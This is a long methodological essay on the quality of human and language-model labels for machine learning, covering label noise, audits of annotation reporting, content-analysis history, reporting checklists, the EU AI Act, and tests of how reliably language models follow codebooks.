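New test sets can be weak as well. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers evaluated language models on texts from published political science studies, using labels they collected from human coders without training or a pilot. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though raw agreement exceeded 85%. The researchers note that trained coders would probably have done better. They compared the new labels with the original ones for three studies, and with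 subject experts' labels for parts of two others, and judged the new labels a reasonable benchmark. Comparing labels from different groups is more informative than calculating agreement among the same coders again, because a second group may not share the first group's misreadings.

Another way to check a test set is to have people judge whether the model's answers are correct. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) did this for entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right person, place or thing. Usually, annotators write down the answer first, and a model scores only if it matches exactly. Verifying answers afterwards can give the model credit for a correct answer that the original annotator didn't think of. But people may approve a plausible answer that they would never have given themselves, so it helps to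 mix in the original labels without saying which are which.

### When noisy labels are good enough

The protocol's critics can cite strong evidence that models tolerate random errors in training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correct label, they added 100 labels chosen at random, and the networks still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly.

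With ten digits, 100 random labels include about ten for each digit. Adding the one correct label gives the correct digit about 11, compared with about ten for every other digit. Over thousands of images, this small difference is enough for the network to learn the correct digits. The more random labels there are, the more data it needs.

Only a small minority of the training labels in the experiment were correct, but the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of image. If coders label most joking insults in a dialect as threats, the wrong label is the most common one, and adding more data labelled the same way will not fix the error. The experiment also used correct labels for testing. If the test labels had been as noisy as the training labels, even a perfect network would have scored only about 11%.

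Random noise also affects the choice between labelling more items and having more coders label each one. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels from coders who are each right 80% of the time. They can label 3,000 posts once, or label 1,000 posts three times and take a majority vote, which raises the accuracy of the labels to about 90%. If the mistakes are random, training can average them out across posts, since a threat that occurs in 1% of posts will get about 30 labels either way. Labelling each post once spreads those labels over 30 different wordings instead of ten, and variety usually helps a model handle new posts.

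In a 2021 guide to classifying news articles, Barberá and colleagues therefore recommend one coder per document. Single coding did well in simulations by Oschatz and colleagues, which is consistent with this advice, but the simulations don't show what happens on real text.

The case for labelling each item only once is strongest when unlabelled items cost almost nothing. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, found that repeated labelling can be better when labels are noisy, and that its advantage grows when the items cost money. Suppose each medical scan costs $1 to obtain and each label costs 10 cents. For $1,300, a hospital could get about 1,180 scans with one label each or 1,000 scans with three labels each. Giving up about 15% of the scans for much better labels looks like a good trade. Sheng and colleagues also found that choosing which items to relabel works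 better than relabelling all of them.

Adding more training items also helps less after a certain point. In the simulation in *Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning to Replace Human Content Coders*, the effect of sample size tended to be nonlinear, while coder reliability and category frequency both strongly affected performance. Fussell, Mazrui and Holmes (2022), in *Machine learning for automated content analysis*, trained a classifier on students' answers to a physics survey. The classifier consistently reached substantial agreement with human coding once the training set had more than 600 answers, including 80 to 100 with each code.

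These numbers come from one survey question and will not suit every task, but the count for each code is the more useful one. If 2% of posts are threats, a developer needs to label 4,000 posts to expect 80 examples. Labelling 1,333 posts three times each takes the same amount of work but would give about 27, which is a good reason to spend the budget on more posts. Fussell and colleagues also found that a classifier could work on answers from a different setting, but could be less reliable if the codes were more or less common there.

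Single coding also prevents a team from measuring agreement between coders, because no item is labelled twice. The developer has to assign posts to coders at random, or the model may learn one coder's habits as if they were features of a forum. If all the coders share a bias, voting is no better than single coding, and the money would be better spent on recruiting someone who doesn't share it.

Most projects can therefore spend less on labelling each training post than on each test post. One coder is enough for most training posts, with a random sample labelled twice to measure agreement and look for patterns in the disagreements. Several coders should label each test post independently and reconcile their differences carefully, because a model can average out random errors in its training data, but errors in the test labels still affect its score. Song and colleagues' figure of 1,300 documents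 suggests that even a small team can afford this.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

All these calculations treat an error as a departure from a true label. Labels without such errors can still misrepresent the construct. According to *How We Do Things With Words*, a guide to analysing text as social and cultural data, accuracy against human labels may be a better indication of reliability than of validity when there is no objective way to settle what a text means. A high score then shows that the model reproduces the human labels, and researchers need other evidence that those labels capture the construct.

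The classifier that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces may have been detecting smiles, which are common in networking profiles and rare in mugshots. If 90% of the people in the networking photos smiled and only 5% of those in the mugshots did, a program that labelled every unsmiling person a criminal would correctly classify 90% of the networking photos and 95% of the mugshots. Its accuracy on equal numbers of each would be 92.5%.

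Neither voting nor Dawid and Skene's model would have changed the labels, since nobody disagreed about which photos were mugshots. A better test would have used new photographs of convicted and unconvicted people, all taken in the same room with the same neutral expression. On these photographs, a model that only detected smiles would have been right about 50% of the time. Even a model that passed this test would only have learned to predict convictions, which depend partly on whom the police arrest and whom the courts find guilty.

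Health spending failed as a label for illness in a different way. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has good access to doctors and care costing $10,000 a year, while the other has poor access and care costing $7,000. A model trained on costs correctly predicts both amounts. If a hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient will get it. The test labels are also costs, so both predictions are scored as correct.

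Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the model's scores with the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could detect the bias only because the medical records covered health as well as spending.

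## What machine-learning papers report about their labels, and what rules require

Readers of a machine-learning paper rarely have separate evidence to check its labels against, like the medical records that exposed the flaw in the cost labels. They have to judge the labels by the paper's description of how people made them, if there is one. Several teams have used content analysis to examine how much these descriptions contain. They wrote codebooks with questions such as whether a paper describes coder training, and applied them to samples of papers.

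### Two audits by Geiger and colleagues

For the 2020 audit, Geiger and colleagues coded 164 papers, mostly preprints, that used Twitter data for purposes ranging from spam detection to public health. In 74 of them, the researchers had produced new labels by hand. The 2021 audit covered a random sample of 200 papers from across the sciences and humanities, published between 2013 and 2018, and 45 of them had new human labels.

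| Papers with new human labels | 2020 audit (74 papers) | 2021 audit (45 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No information on who the coders were | 24% | 42% |
| Formal instructions, with definitions or examples | 43% | 47% |
| Coder training | 15% | 16% |
| More than one coder for some or all items | 50% | 13% |
| An agreement statistic | 35% | 7% |
| A link to the labelled data | 11% | 11% |

The audits calculate the share of papers that report agreement only among those with overlapping coders, which gives 26 of 37 in 2020 and three of six in 2021. The table instead divides by all the papers with new labels, because a paper with a single coder also leaves readers without an agreement figure.

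Eleven of the Twitter papers used crowdworkers, and none stated what the workers earned. No paper in the 2021 audit mentioned a crowdwork platform, and 31 of the 45 gave no information about any kind of compensation.

The two audits differ most on overlapping coders. Both samples are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for six papers out of 45 is about 6% to 26%. The mix of tasks probably explains more of the difference. Many of the Twitter papers came from fields where several people customarily label the same text. The broader sample included five papers in which people labelled data about themselves, for example by performing a requested gesture while a sensor recorded it, and a second coder would add little to such labels. Without those five papers, the share with overlapping coders would still be at most 15%.

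Papers varied widely in both audits. Geiger and colleagues scored each paper by the share of applicable questions it answered. The scores formed two rough clusters, one of papers that gave very little information and another of those that gave a good deal. In 2021, about two-thirds of the papers with new labels left more than half of the questions unanswered. Journal articles averaged 0.53 and conference papers 0.31, perhaps because conference papers are shorter and go through only one round of review. The three broad groups of fields did not differ significantly.

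The 2021 audit also found that 58 of the 103 papers that used human labels, or appeared to, relied entirely on labels from an existing dataset. Any gap in the description of a popular dataset therefore affects many later papers. In 39 of the 141 papers that presented a new classifier, the audit's coders had to infer from context that people had made the labels.

### What an omission can mean

Researchers may carry out a step without reporting it in their paper. In the 2021 audit, six papers described overlapping coders, eight indicated that there were none, and 31 gave no information. The share of projects with overlapping coders could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 31 had them, to 82%, if all did. The share that trained their coders could be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

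Geiger and colleagues think that researchers who did not mention overlapping coders probably had none. That seems right, because overlapping coders are expensive and researchers who paid for them have good reason to say so. But a paper may leave out a cheap or routine step even if it was done. Several papers on land use described in detail the established scheme for classifying aerial photographs, but not who had applied it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the more firmly a practice is established in a field, the less often papers might report it.

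Other omissions have to do with publishing. Journals and conferences limit the length of papers, and reviewers may ask researchers to cut methodological detail. Reporting such detail also invites criticism, and Geiger and colleagues admit that they were tempted to leave out their own agreement figures.

The audits therefore show what readers can find out, but give only loose limits on what researchers do. A form with a question about training will easily fix the problem if researchers train their coders but don't report it. If they don't train them, the form will expose the gap without changing the labels. Surveys of researchers or observation of labelling projects would help show which is more common, and Geiger and colleagues recommend both.

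### The audits by their own standard

The students who coded papers for the 2021 audit often disagreed before they met to discuss them. Across 16 questions, they all gave the same answer in an average of 48% of cases, and the mean alpha was 0.356. Alpha was highest, at 0.670, for the question of whether a paper presented a new classifier. It did not exceed 0.52 for any other question, and was only 0.097 for the one about screening crowdworkers.

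Geiger and colleagues are right that lopsided answers explain part of this, but wrong that alpha assumes all answers are equally likely, which is an assumption of Bennett's S. When students recorded whether a paper reported an agreement statistic, 86% of their first answers matched the final one, but alpha was 0.12 because the final answer for nearly every paper was "not applicable".

Lopsided answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 73% of the students' first answers matched the final ones across all questions, even without correcting for chance. For the question about formal instructions, the figure was 67%. So the students made many mistakes, or at least often changed their minds.

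Some of these mistakes count several times. A student who wrongly decided that a paper had no new labels would mark the later questions "not applicable" and could disagree with the others on as many as 11 further questions. Calculating alpha only for papers that every student judged to contain new labels would remove this effect. The team published all the first-round labels, so anyone can do this calculation.

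Their other explanation was oversights in long papers, but a comparable project suggests that more expert coders working in a narrower field can code such papers reliably. In *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses* (Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues, 2014), two coders answered six similar questions about 581 research articles, all from communication journals, and reached alphas between 0.84 and 0.93. Both were experienced content analysts who had completed several practice rounds and three pilots. The students, by contrast, had to find up to 15 kinds of information in papers from dozens of specialities.

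The low agreement weakens the main findings less than one might expect, because at least four people read every paper in the 2021 audit. If each reader independently misses a relevant passage 40% of the time, all four will miss it in only 2.6% of cases. In the other cases, at least one reader can point to the passage in the meeting.

Discussion helps less with vague passages. Geiger and colleagues counted training only if coders received feedback or could ask questions, so a paper whose coders had only watched an instructional video did not qualify. Another team might define training differently. The same person led both audits and had the final say. If that person tended to read unclear descriptions as "no information", the habit would affect every row of the results. A second team could test for this by using the published instructions to code and reconcile a few dozen of the same papers.

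For 2020, Geiger and colleagues report raw agreement instead of alpha. In the paper's appendix, mean agreement rises from 66.7% in the first round to 84.4% in the second; the 84.8% in the main text is the second-round median. But five people coded each paper in the first round and only two or three did in the second, which makes full agreement more likely. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each coder independently gives the standard one 92% of the time. Five coders will all agree in about 66% of cases, three in 78% and two in 85%. Having fewer coders could therefore explain nearly all of the rise, even if the revised rules and the summary of earlier labels had no effect.

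Geiger and colleagues ask other researchers to report an alpha, though their own was 0.356. They argue that such coefficients matter most when a project settles disagreements by vote or has only one coder for most items. That is partly right, since the coefficient does not cover the labels after discussion. But measuring agreement was still useful to them, because the low rates convinced the team not to rely on votes or single coders. Their experience supports the demand that researchers measure and publish agreement, but it counts against a fixed pass mark, at least for projects that can show how they corrected their coders' mistakes.

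### Newer audits of language datasets

Two later audits covered natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the texts. Of those 298, 22% mentioned a pilot, 18% mentioned training and 52% reported agreement. Only one mentioned training experts, although experts also have to learn a new codebook.

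Researchers were especially vague about how they reconciled several coders' answers into one. Klie and colleagues could not identify the method for 46% of the datasets with labels. Where they could, it was usually a majority vote. They found two papers that used Dawid and Skene's model, which had been published more than forty years earlier.

Klie and colleagues rated the quality management behind 30% of the datasets as subpar, about 45% as sufficient and 25% as excellent. They gave the subpar rating when a paper reported no agreement figure, manual inspection or other check beyond combining several coders' labels. A team that checked its labels but didn't report the checks would also be rated subpar, so the 30% reflects reporting as well as quality management. The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, since it came from leading conferences and journals and from a website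 where volunteers list well-known datasets.

This audit also departs from the protocol, because only one of the three researchers coded the papers. The coding took more than 100 hours and included several passes to make the labels consistent. Repeated passes can improve stability, but they can't show whether a second person would have given the same ratings. Klie and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the cost and expertise required as reasons.

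*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. A language model extracted the information from the papers. They gave the source of the coders for 90% of the tasks and the number of items for 86%, but described training for only 19% and released the guidelines for 34%.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked the model against 72 tasks that 12 researchers had coded and discussed. Before discussion, the researchers' alpha was 0.585. Alpha was above 0.8 for facts that papers usually state outright, such as pay, and lower where coders had to interpret a loose description. This supports part of the explanation by Geiger and colleagues, since even professors and doctoral students disagree about what a vague methods section means.

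The figure may be somewhat too high. The team started with 61 papers and dropped 20, including some where the coders could not agree on how many labelling tasks there were. The team therefore tested the model, which did about as well as the researchers, on papers that were easier to code than some in the full audit. Small differences between categories are therefore doubtful, but a gap as wide as 90% to 19% is probably real.

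Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that researchers report less when they have people judge a model's output than when they build a dataset. Yet a paper's main claim often rests on those judgements. If three people prefer a new translation system to an old one, a reader needs to know whether they speak both languages. The papers gave the coders' language proficiency for only 24% of the tasks.

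The four audits found descriptions of labeler training for 15%, 16%, 18% and 19% of papers or tasks. Separate teams got these similar results with different samples and coders, and probably different definitions, which is better evidence for the finding than a high alpha within any one team would be.

### The record of content analysis

The argument for borrowing the protocol would be weaker if content analysts did not follow it themselves. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, examined 200 content analyses from 1994 to 1998 and found that 69% reported a reliability check. Only 9% reported the amount of coder training, and a third did not report how many people did the coding. Among the articles that discussed reliability, 41% gave a figure for at least one specific variable and 26% explained how the coders resolved disagreements.

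Lombard and colleagues compared their results with earlier reviews, including one by Riffe and Freitag and one by Pasadeos and colleagues. Together with the later reviews, these show slow improvement:

| Review | Years covered | Content analyses | Reported a reliability check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riffe and Freitag | 1971–1995 | 486 | 56% |
| Pasadeos and colleagues | 1988–1993 | 163 | 49% |
| Lombard and colleagues | 1994–1998 | 200 | 69% |
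| Riffe and colleagues | 1998–2004 | 80 | 74% |
| Lovejoy and colleagues | 1985–2010 | 581 | 76% |

The reviews cover different journals, so small differences between rows mean little. But Riffe and Freitag reviewed 25 years of one journal and found that the share rose from 50% in the early 1970s to 72% in the early 1990s.

Reliability checks can also be poor. In the review by Lovejoy and colleagues, 49% of the articles with a check used a coefficient that corrects for chance, and 27% gave a coefficient for every variable. An average across variables can look good mainly because some, such as a story's date, are easy to code. Only 34% explained how they chose the test items, and that share did not improve in 26 years. Lovejoy and colleagues suggest that textbooks give less guidance on choosing items than on choosing a coefficient.

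*Three Decades of Reliability in Communication Content Analyses*, which extends the record to 2014 and covers 672 articles, found that reliability reporting improved over the whole period but declined slightly at the end. *Mistakes and How to Avoid Mistakes in Using Intercoder Reliability Indices* reports that researchers in two major journals kept misusing some coefficients for 30 years, for example by applying them to the wrong number of coders.

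Machine-learning papers report agreement less often than these figures show for content analysis, and report annotator training at least as often. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier papers, because their subject is usually the model, while the labels are the main result of a content analysis. The dataset papers audited by Klie and colleagues are a closer match, and they reported agreement in 52% of cases, about the same rate as communication research in the early 1990s. Content analysis offers machine learning a good protocol, but its history suggests that textbooks and appeals to researchers take decades to change what gets published.

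Lombard and colleagues also had lopsided answers in their own audit. They accepted a variable if alpha was at least 0.70 or if the coders agreed on at least 90% of the articles. The variable for the amount of training passed only by the second rule, with an alpha of 0.66 and 94% agreement. In a later reply to Krippendorff, they asked for clearer guidelines on such cases. The two teams of auditors, nearly twenty years apart, made much the same exception in their own work, but Lombard and colleagues had a rule for it and far higher raw agreement.

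### Templates and checklists

One remedy is a standard document that accompanies a dataset. In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language data, noting that between 33% and 81% of papers at various venues did not name the language they studied. A data statement describes, among other things, which variety of a language the texts are in, who wrote them and who labelled them. Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in the same year, apply to any kind of data. They contain questions about the dataset's purpose, how people collected and labelled the data, who those people were and what they earned, and what the data are suitable for.

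Documents such as datasheets accompany the dataset, so they can help the many researchers who reuse its labels, and they are not subject to conference page limits. However, Klie and colleagues found that the existing templates and checklists concentrate on topics such as bias, the origin of the data and the coders' background. They found none devoted to quality management as a whole. A researcher could fill in a datasheet conscientiously and still leave out the alpha for each category.

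Geiger and colleagues argue that journals, funders and professional societies should set a common minimum for documentation, because when it is voluntary, researchers who disclose more than others become easier targets for critics.

Medicine has used reporting checklists for longer. PRISMA is a 27-item checklist for systematic reviews, studies that gather and assess the existing research on a question. Many journals require it. In one of two assessments of PRISMA that Geiger and colleagues describe, Page and Moher (2017) combined 57 studies and found that reporting had improved since the checklist appeared in 2009. But for nine of the items, fewer than 67% of papers contained the information, and some items remained rare even in papers that claimed to follow PRISMA. Moher is the PRISMA statement's lead author, so he had no obvious motive to understate its success.

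Fleming and colleagues (2014) found that reviews reported more after the checklist spread, but mostly on the items it listed. Researchers who followed the whole checklist still left out other relevant details that rival guidelines had included. The choice of items therefore matters a great deal for labelling too. A checklist that requires kappa but not an account of how the test items were sampled might lead to many more kappas calculated on hand-picked examples.

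In 2022, the main conferences on language processing introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, a set of questions for researchers about their data and coders, among other things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each labelling task by the share of relevant details reported, and compared the scores after 2022 with a continuation of the earlier trend. Scores had risen steadily from 2018 to 2021. They rose modestly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before, and the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain.

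This does not show that the checklist failed. The data cover only four years before the checklist and four years after it, and the earlier growth might have slowed anyway. A similar checklist at another large conference in 2021 may also have changed habits before this one officially began. A comparison with conferences that had no checklist would be more informative. Still, a large effect would probably have been visible.

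One weakness of many checklists is that researchers can answer with a tick. It seems better to ask for the facts themselves, such as the number of coders and the hours of training. For the threat code, a sufficient answer might be:

> Four students, paid $18 an hour, applied version 2 of the codebook (Appendix A) to a random sample of 6,000 posts from one forum. They had two training sessions and a pilot on 100 other posts. Two of them separately labelled the same 600 posts, chosen at random from the 6,000. They agreed on 96%, with an alpha of 0.71 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.82). Agreement on threats was 73%. The project leader, who wrote the codebook, decided the labels for the 24 disputed posts. Each of the other 5,400 posts had one labeller. The dataset includes every original label.

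This takes about a hundred words. A reader can see from it that the threat labels are weaker than one would expect from the 96% figure, that nobody checked most of them, and that the leader's own reading of the codebook decided the disputes. The dataset can still be useful, but a developer would want to relabel the test posts before trusting a score.

### The EU AI Act and technical standards

Journals have no power over companies that sell AI systems without publishing papers, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to them. Article 10 sets requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for credit. A tool that only removes threats from a forum would not normally count as high-risk.

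Article 10 requires developers to manage their data, including its annotation and labelling, in a way that suits the system's purpose. It also mentions the assumptions developers make about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This corresponds to the first step of the protocol, where the researcher states the construct. A company that labels applicants by past hiring decisions would have to consider whether those decisions measure suitability for the job. The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete.

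The article does not mention codebooks, double coding or any agreement coefficient. A company could argue that one coder per item was appropriate for its purpose, and a regulator would have to judge that case by case. This flexibility is reasonable because labelling tasks differ so much, but it leaves the law close to what Laux and colleagues call a standard, with the details still to be worked out. Another part of the act requires developers to keep technical documentation, including their labelling procedures, for the authorities. They need not publish it, so it will seldom help outside researchers assess the labels.

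These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Developers should check the consolidated text of the act before relying on any of these dates.

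Technical standards can supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, began to appear in 2024. It has separate parts on terms, quality measures, management and processes, and the last of these includes guidance on organising the labelling of training data. The series is voluntary, and readers have to buy it. A company gains a legal presumption that it meets the AI Act only by following European standards that the Commission has formally recognised for that purpose, so following ISO/IEC 5259 does not by itself create that presumption.

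Under standards of this kind, an organisation must set quality requirements and check them, but it generally chooses the target values itself. A developer who buys labels can put those values in the contract, which could require, for example, two independent coders for every test item, a minimum level of agreement on the rare category and delivery of all the original labels. A supplier's certificate of good data management would not guarantee any of these.

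## Language models as coders

Large language models can now do much of the coding that researchers used to give to students and crowdworkers. The researcher puts the codebook and a text into a prompt, and the model returns a category. This method needs no training set. Haman (2026) calculates in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that several good models can label 50,000 short posts for between one and five dollars. Because the labels cost so little, the main difficulty is checking their quality.

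### From codebook to prompt

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) rewrote three political science codebooks in a format that suits both people and models. Each category has a definition, notes on what does and doesn't count, and examples, which is close to the format that MacQueen and colleagues proposed for human coders. A description of the task comes before the categories, and the text to be coded comes after them, followed by a reminder to reply with one label and nothing else.

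One of the codebooks, on political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single crowd that turns violent. A note adds that students fighting the police belong under "violent political demonstration". In the test text, schoolboys demonstrating for the release of a detained student met a security force, and scuffles and shooting followed. The model chose "violent political demonstration", which fits the note. The entry for the threat code could likewise go into a prompt almost unchanged.

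Most steps of the protocol have a counterpart:

| Step | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Construct and coding unit | The researcher does the same work as before |
| Codebook | It becomes the main part of the prompt |
| Training | The prompt contains examples, or the researcher trains the model further on labelled texts (fine-tuning) |
| Pilot | The researcher tries the prompt on texts outside the final data and revises it |
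| Independent coding | Each text goes into a new session, so earlier answers can't affect later ones |
| Agreement | Repeated runs test stability, and comparison with people tests reproducibility |
| Reconciliation | Several models vote, or a person decides the disputed texts |
| Reporting | The paper also gives the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings |

A pilot is less likely to expose gaps in a codebook when the coder is a language model. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that human coders ask whether labour strikes count, or how many people make a protest. A model usually returns a plausible label without raising the question, so the researcher may never notice the gap. One existing codebook requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes, another requires a large number and includes strikes, and a third has no minimum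 size. A researcher who only asks a model "Is this a protest?" won't know which of these concepts the labels measure.

A model also lacks the decisions that a human team makes in meetings and never writes down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook for credit-claiming whose developers reported an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who had only the released codebook reached about 0.43. Like those coders, a model has only the written codebook, so using one is a demanding test of the text.

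The best codebook for a model may differ from the best one for people. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), codebooks that models had revised with targeted advice from experts produced better model labels than one that experts had revised for months. A codebook tuned this way may be harder for people to use. If the researcher gives human coders a different version, some of their disagreements with the model will come from differences between the two versions.

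### Running the same model again

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was an early study that popularized the use of language models as coders. It gave ChatGPT, crowdworkers and trained political science students the same instructions for labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation. ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the price.

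Gilardi and colleagues also reported "intercoder agreement" of 56% for the crowdworkers, 79% for the students and 91% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure rose to 97% at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. But the figures for people compare two different coders, while ChatGPT's compare two runs of the same model. Content analysts call agreement between repeated codings by the same coder stability, and the fair comparison would be with one student who coded the same tweets twice. High stability is easy for a program to achieve, since even a keyword search returns the same results each time it is run on the same tweets.

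A harder test of a model's reliability is to change something that shouldn't affect its results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* distinguishes three checks, which compare repeated samples from one model and prompt, different wordings of the prompt, and different models. In its demonstrations, choices such as wording and model changed the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

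The order of the codebook's entries shouldn't affect a model's labels either. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small open models could code who did what to whom in news reports. The codebook distinguishes between announcing a hunger strike (a threat), holding one (a protest), and ending one after negotiations (a concession). Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases to the bare category names raised the average F1 across categories from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the labels on a subset of 312 examples. An ordinary accuracy test with one fixed prompt would not have revealed this.

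### Why agreement between models is weaker evidence

If three people who have never met independently give a post the same label, the codebook is a likely reason. Three language models may agree because they learned from much of the same internet text and their developers tuned them in similar ways. In this respect they resemble human coders who trained together. Researchers can check those coders' labels against the labels of someone who didn't attend the training, but they have no comparably independent model to use as a check.

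*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. If a question has four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time. Two related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, matched more than 99.8% of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so a researcher can't avoid shared errors by choosing better models.

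*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an equally striking result that proves less. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, but each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters scatter their guesses independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The shared outcomes alone would give their errors a correlation of about 0.86.

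Shared errors also limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. If three models always make the same mistakes, their majority label is no more accurate than any one model's, even though their alpha is 1. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because it at least shows which texts a person should check.

### Whether models follow the definitions

A language model has already learned a common meaning of "riot" or "protest" before a researcher gives it a definition. Halterman and Keith devised several tests of whether a model's labels follow the common meaning or the researcher's definition. In one, they added a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and they inserted a sentence about elephants into some documents. A label should change only when both the rule and the sentence are present. In other tests, they replaced the category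 names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" or attached each name to a different category's definition.

The two small models tested fully, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did poorly on the elephant test and worse with neutral or swapped names. A reading of the outputs found similar mistakes. One model labelled a sentence supporting education funding as pro-welfare, although the entry for that category excludes education. Fine-tuning on hand-coded examples helped a great deal, raising one model's F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82.

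It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to use the codebook. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this on the same three datasets by reassigning the definitions among the labels. If the definition of a rally now has the label "march", a model that follows the codebook should label rallies as marches. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B gave these results, averaged over ten reassignments:

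| Dataset | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

After fine-tuning on each dataset, two models kept the original label more often in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the reassigned definitions more often in only one case, by 2 points. So the better scores came largely from reproducing the original coders' labels. If a model learned from data in which conditional threats were marked No, and a developer later changes that rule, a new sentence in the prompt may not be enough to change the model's labels. Examples in the prompt can help, and Mishra and colleagues found that relabelling the examples to match the new definitions greatly improved the results.

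Swapping names is an artificial test, though. A person given a codebook in which "march" meant a rally might suspect a misprint. Mishra and colleagues note that their test doesn't show whether models can learn a new boundary for a category, which is what most codebooks require. They also tested only open models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the best current models.

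Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, used a more realistic conflict. They gave nine models definitions of toxicity taken from the wrong dataset, such as a definition of hate speech for messages between gamers. The labels shifted systematically towards the supplied definition, but the models' stated confidence did not fall, so a researcher could not have used it to detect the mismatch.

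Casanova and colleagues also found that adding the right definition or examples to the prompt corrected 34.8% of the errors models made when given only the name of the task. Errors made with high confidence were especially hard to correct. A simple precaution is to ask each candidate model to explain the concept in its own words, then compare its explanation with the codebook. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a moderate correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

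### Near-perfect scores on clear cases

Haman's ContentBench benchmark shows how much cheap models had improved by September 2025. Its first dataset has 1,000 invented posts about academic research, which a model must sort into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and statements of procedure. One post praises a trial as an example of scalable impact because it raised exam results by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models Haman tested labelled this post as sarcastic criticism.

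The best models matched 97% to 99% or more of the reference labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, matched 79.6% on the half of the posts balanced across the five categories. Old findings that models can't handle irony are therefore a poor guide to newer models. Size still mattered, since a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer recognised only 4% of a set of difficult sarcastic posts.

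GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled them. Haman kept a post only if all three models agreed on its label, then checked every label himself. Other Gemini models got the four highest scores. They may be good coders, or they may share tendencies with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped write and label the posts. Requiring unanimity also removes borderline posts, where a codebook is most needed. Haman therefore describes the scores as agreement on clearly classifiable cases, not as parity with trained human teams.

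Another weakness of the difficult set is that it contains only sarcastic posts, so a model that labelled every post as sarcastic would score 100% on it. The balanced set protects against this, and the best models scored well on both sets.

### People and models on the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues compared models with people without assuming that either had the right answers. They took one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each concept. The paper's three authors and 13 models labelled the texts using the same codebooks. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with the studies grouped by how well the three authors agreed with each other.

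| | Seven more reliable tasks | Seven less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with the authors, except Mistral-7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Mistral-7B, the oldest model, did worse. The others agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with one another.

People and models also tended to disagree on the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one author at a time and checked whether the other two had agreed. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the author who was set aside on 89% of texts where the other two agreed, but on only 66% where they were split. Two models chosen at random also gave different labels more often when the authors were split, 25% of the time compared with about 7.5% when all three agreed.

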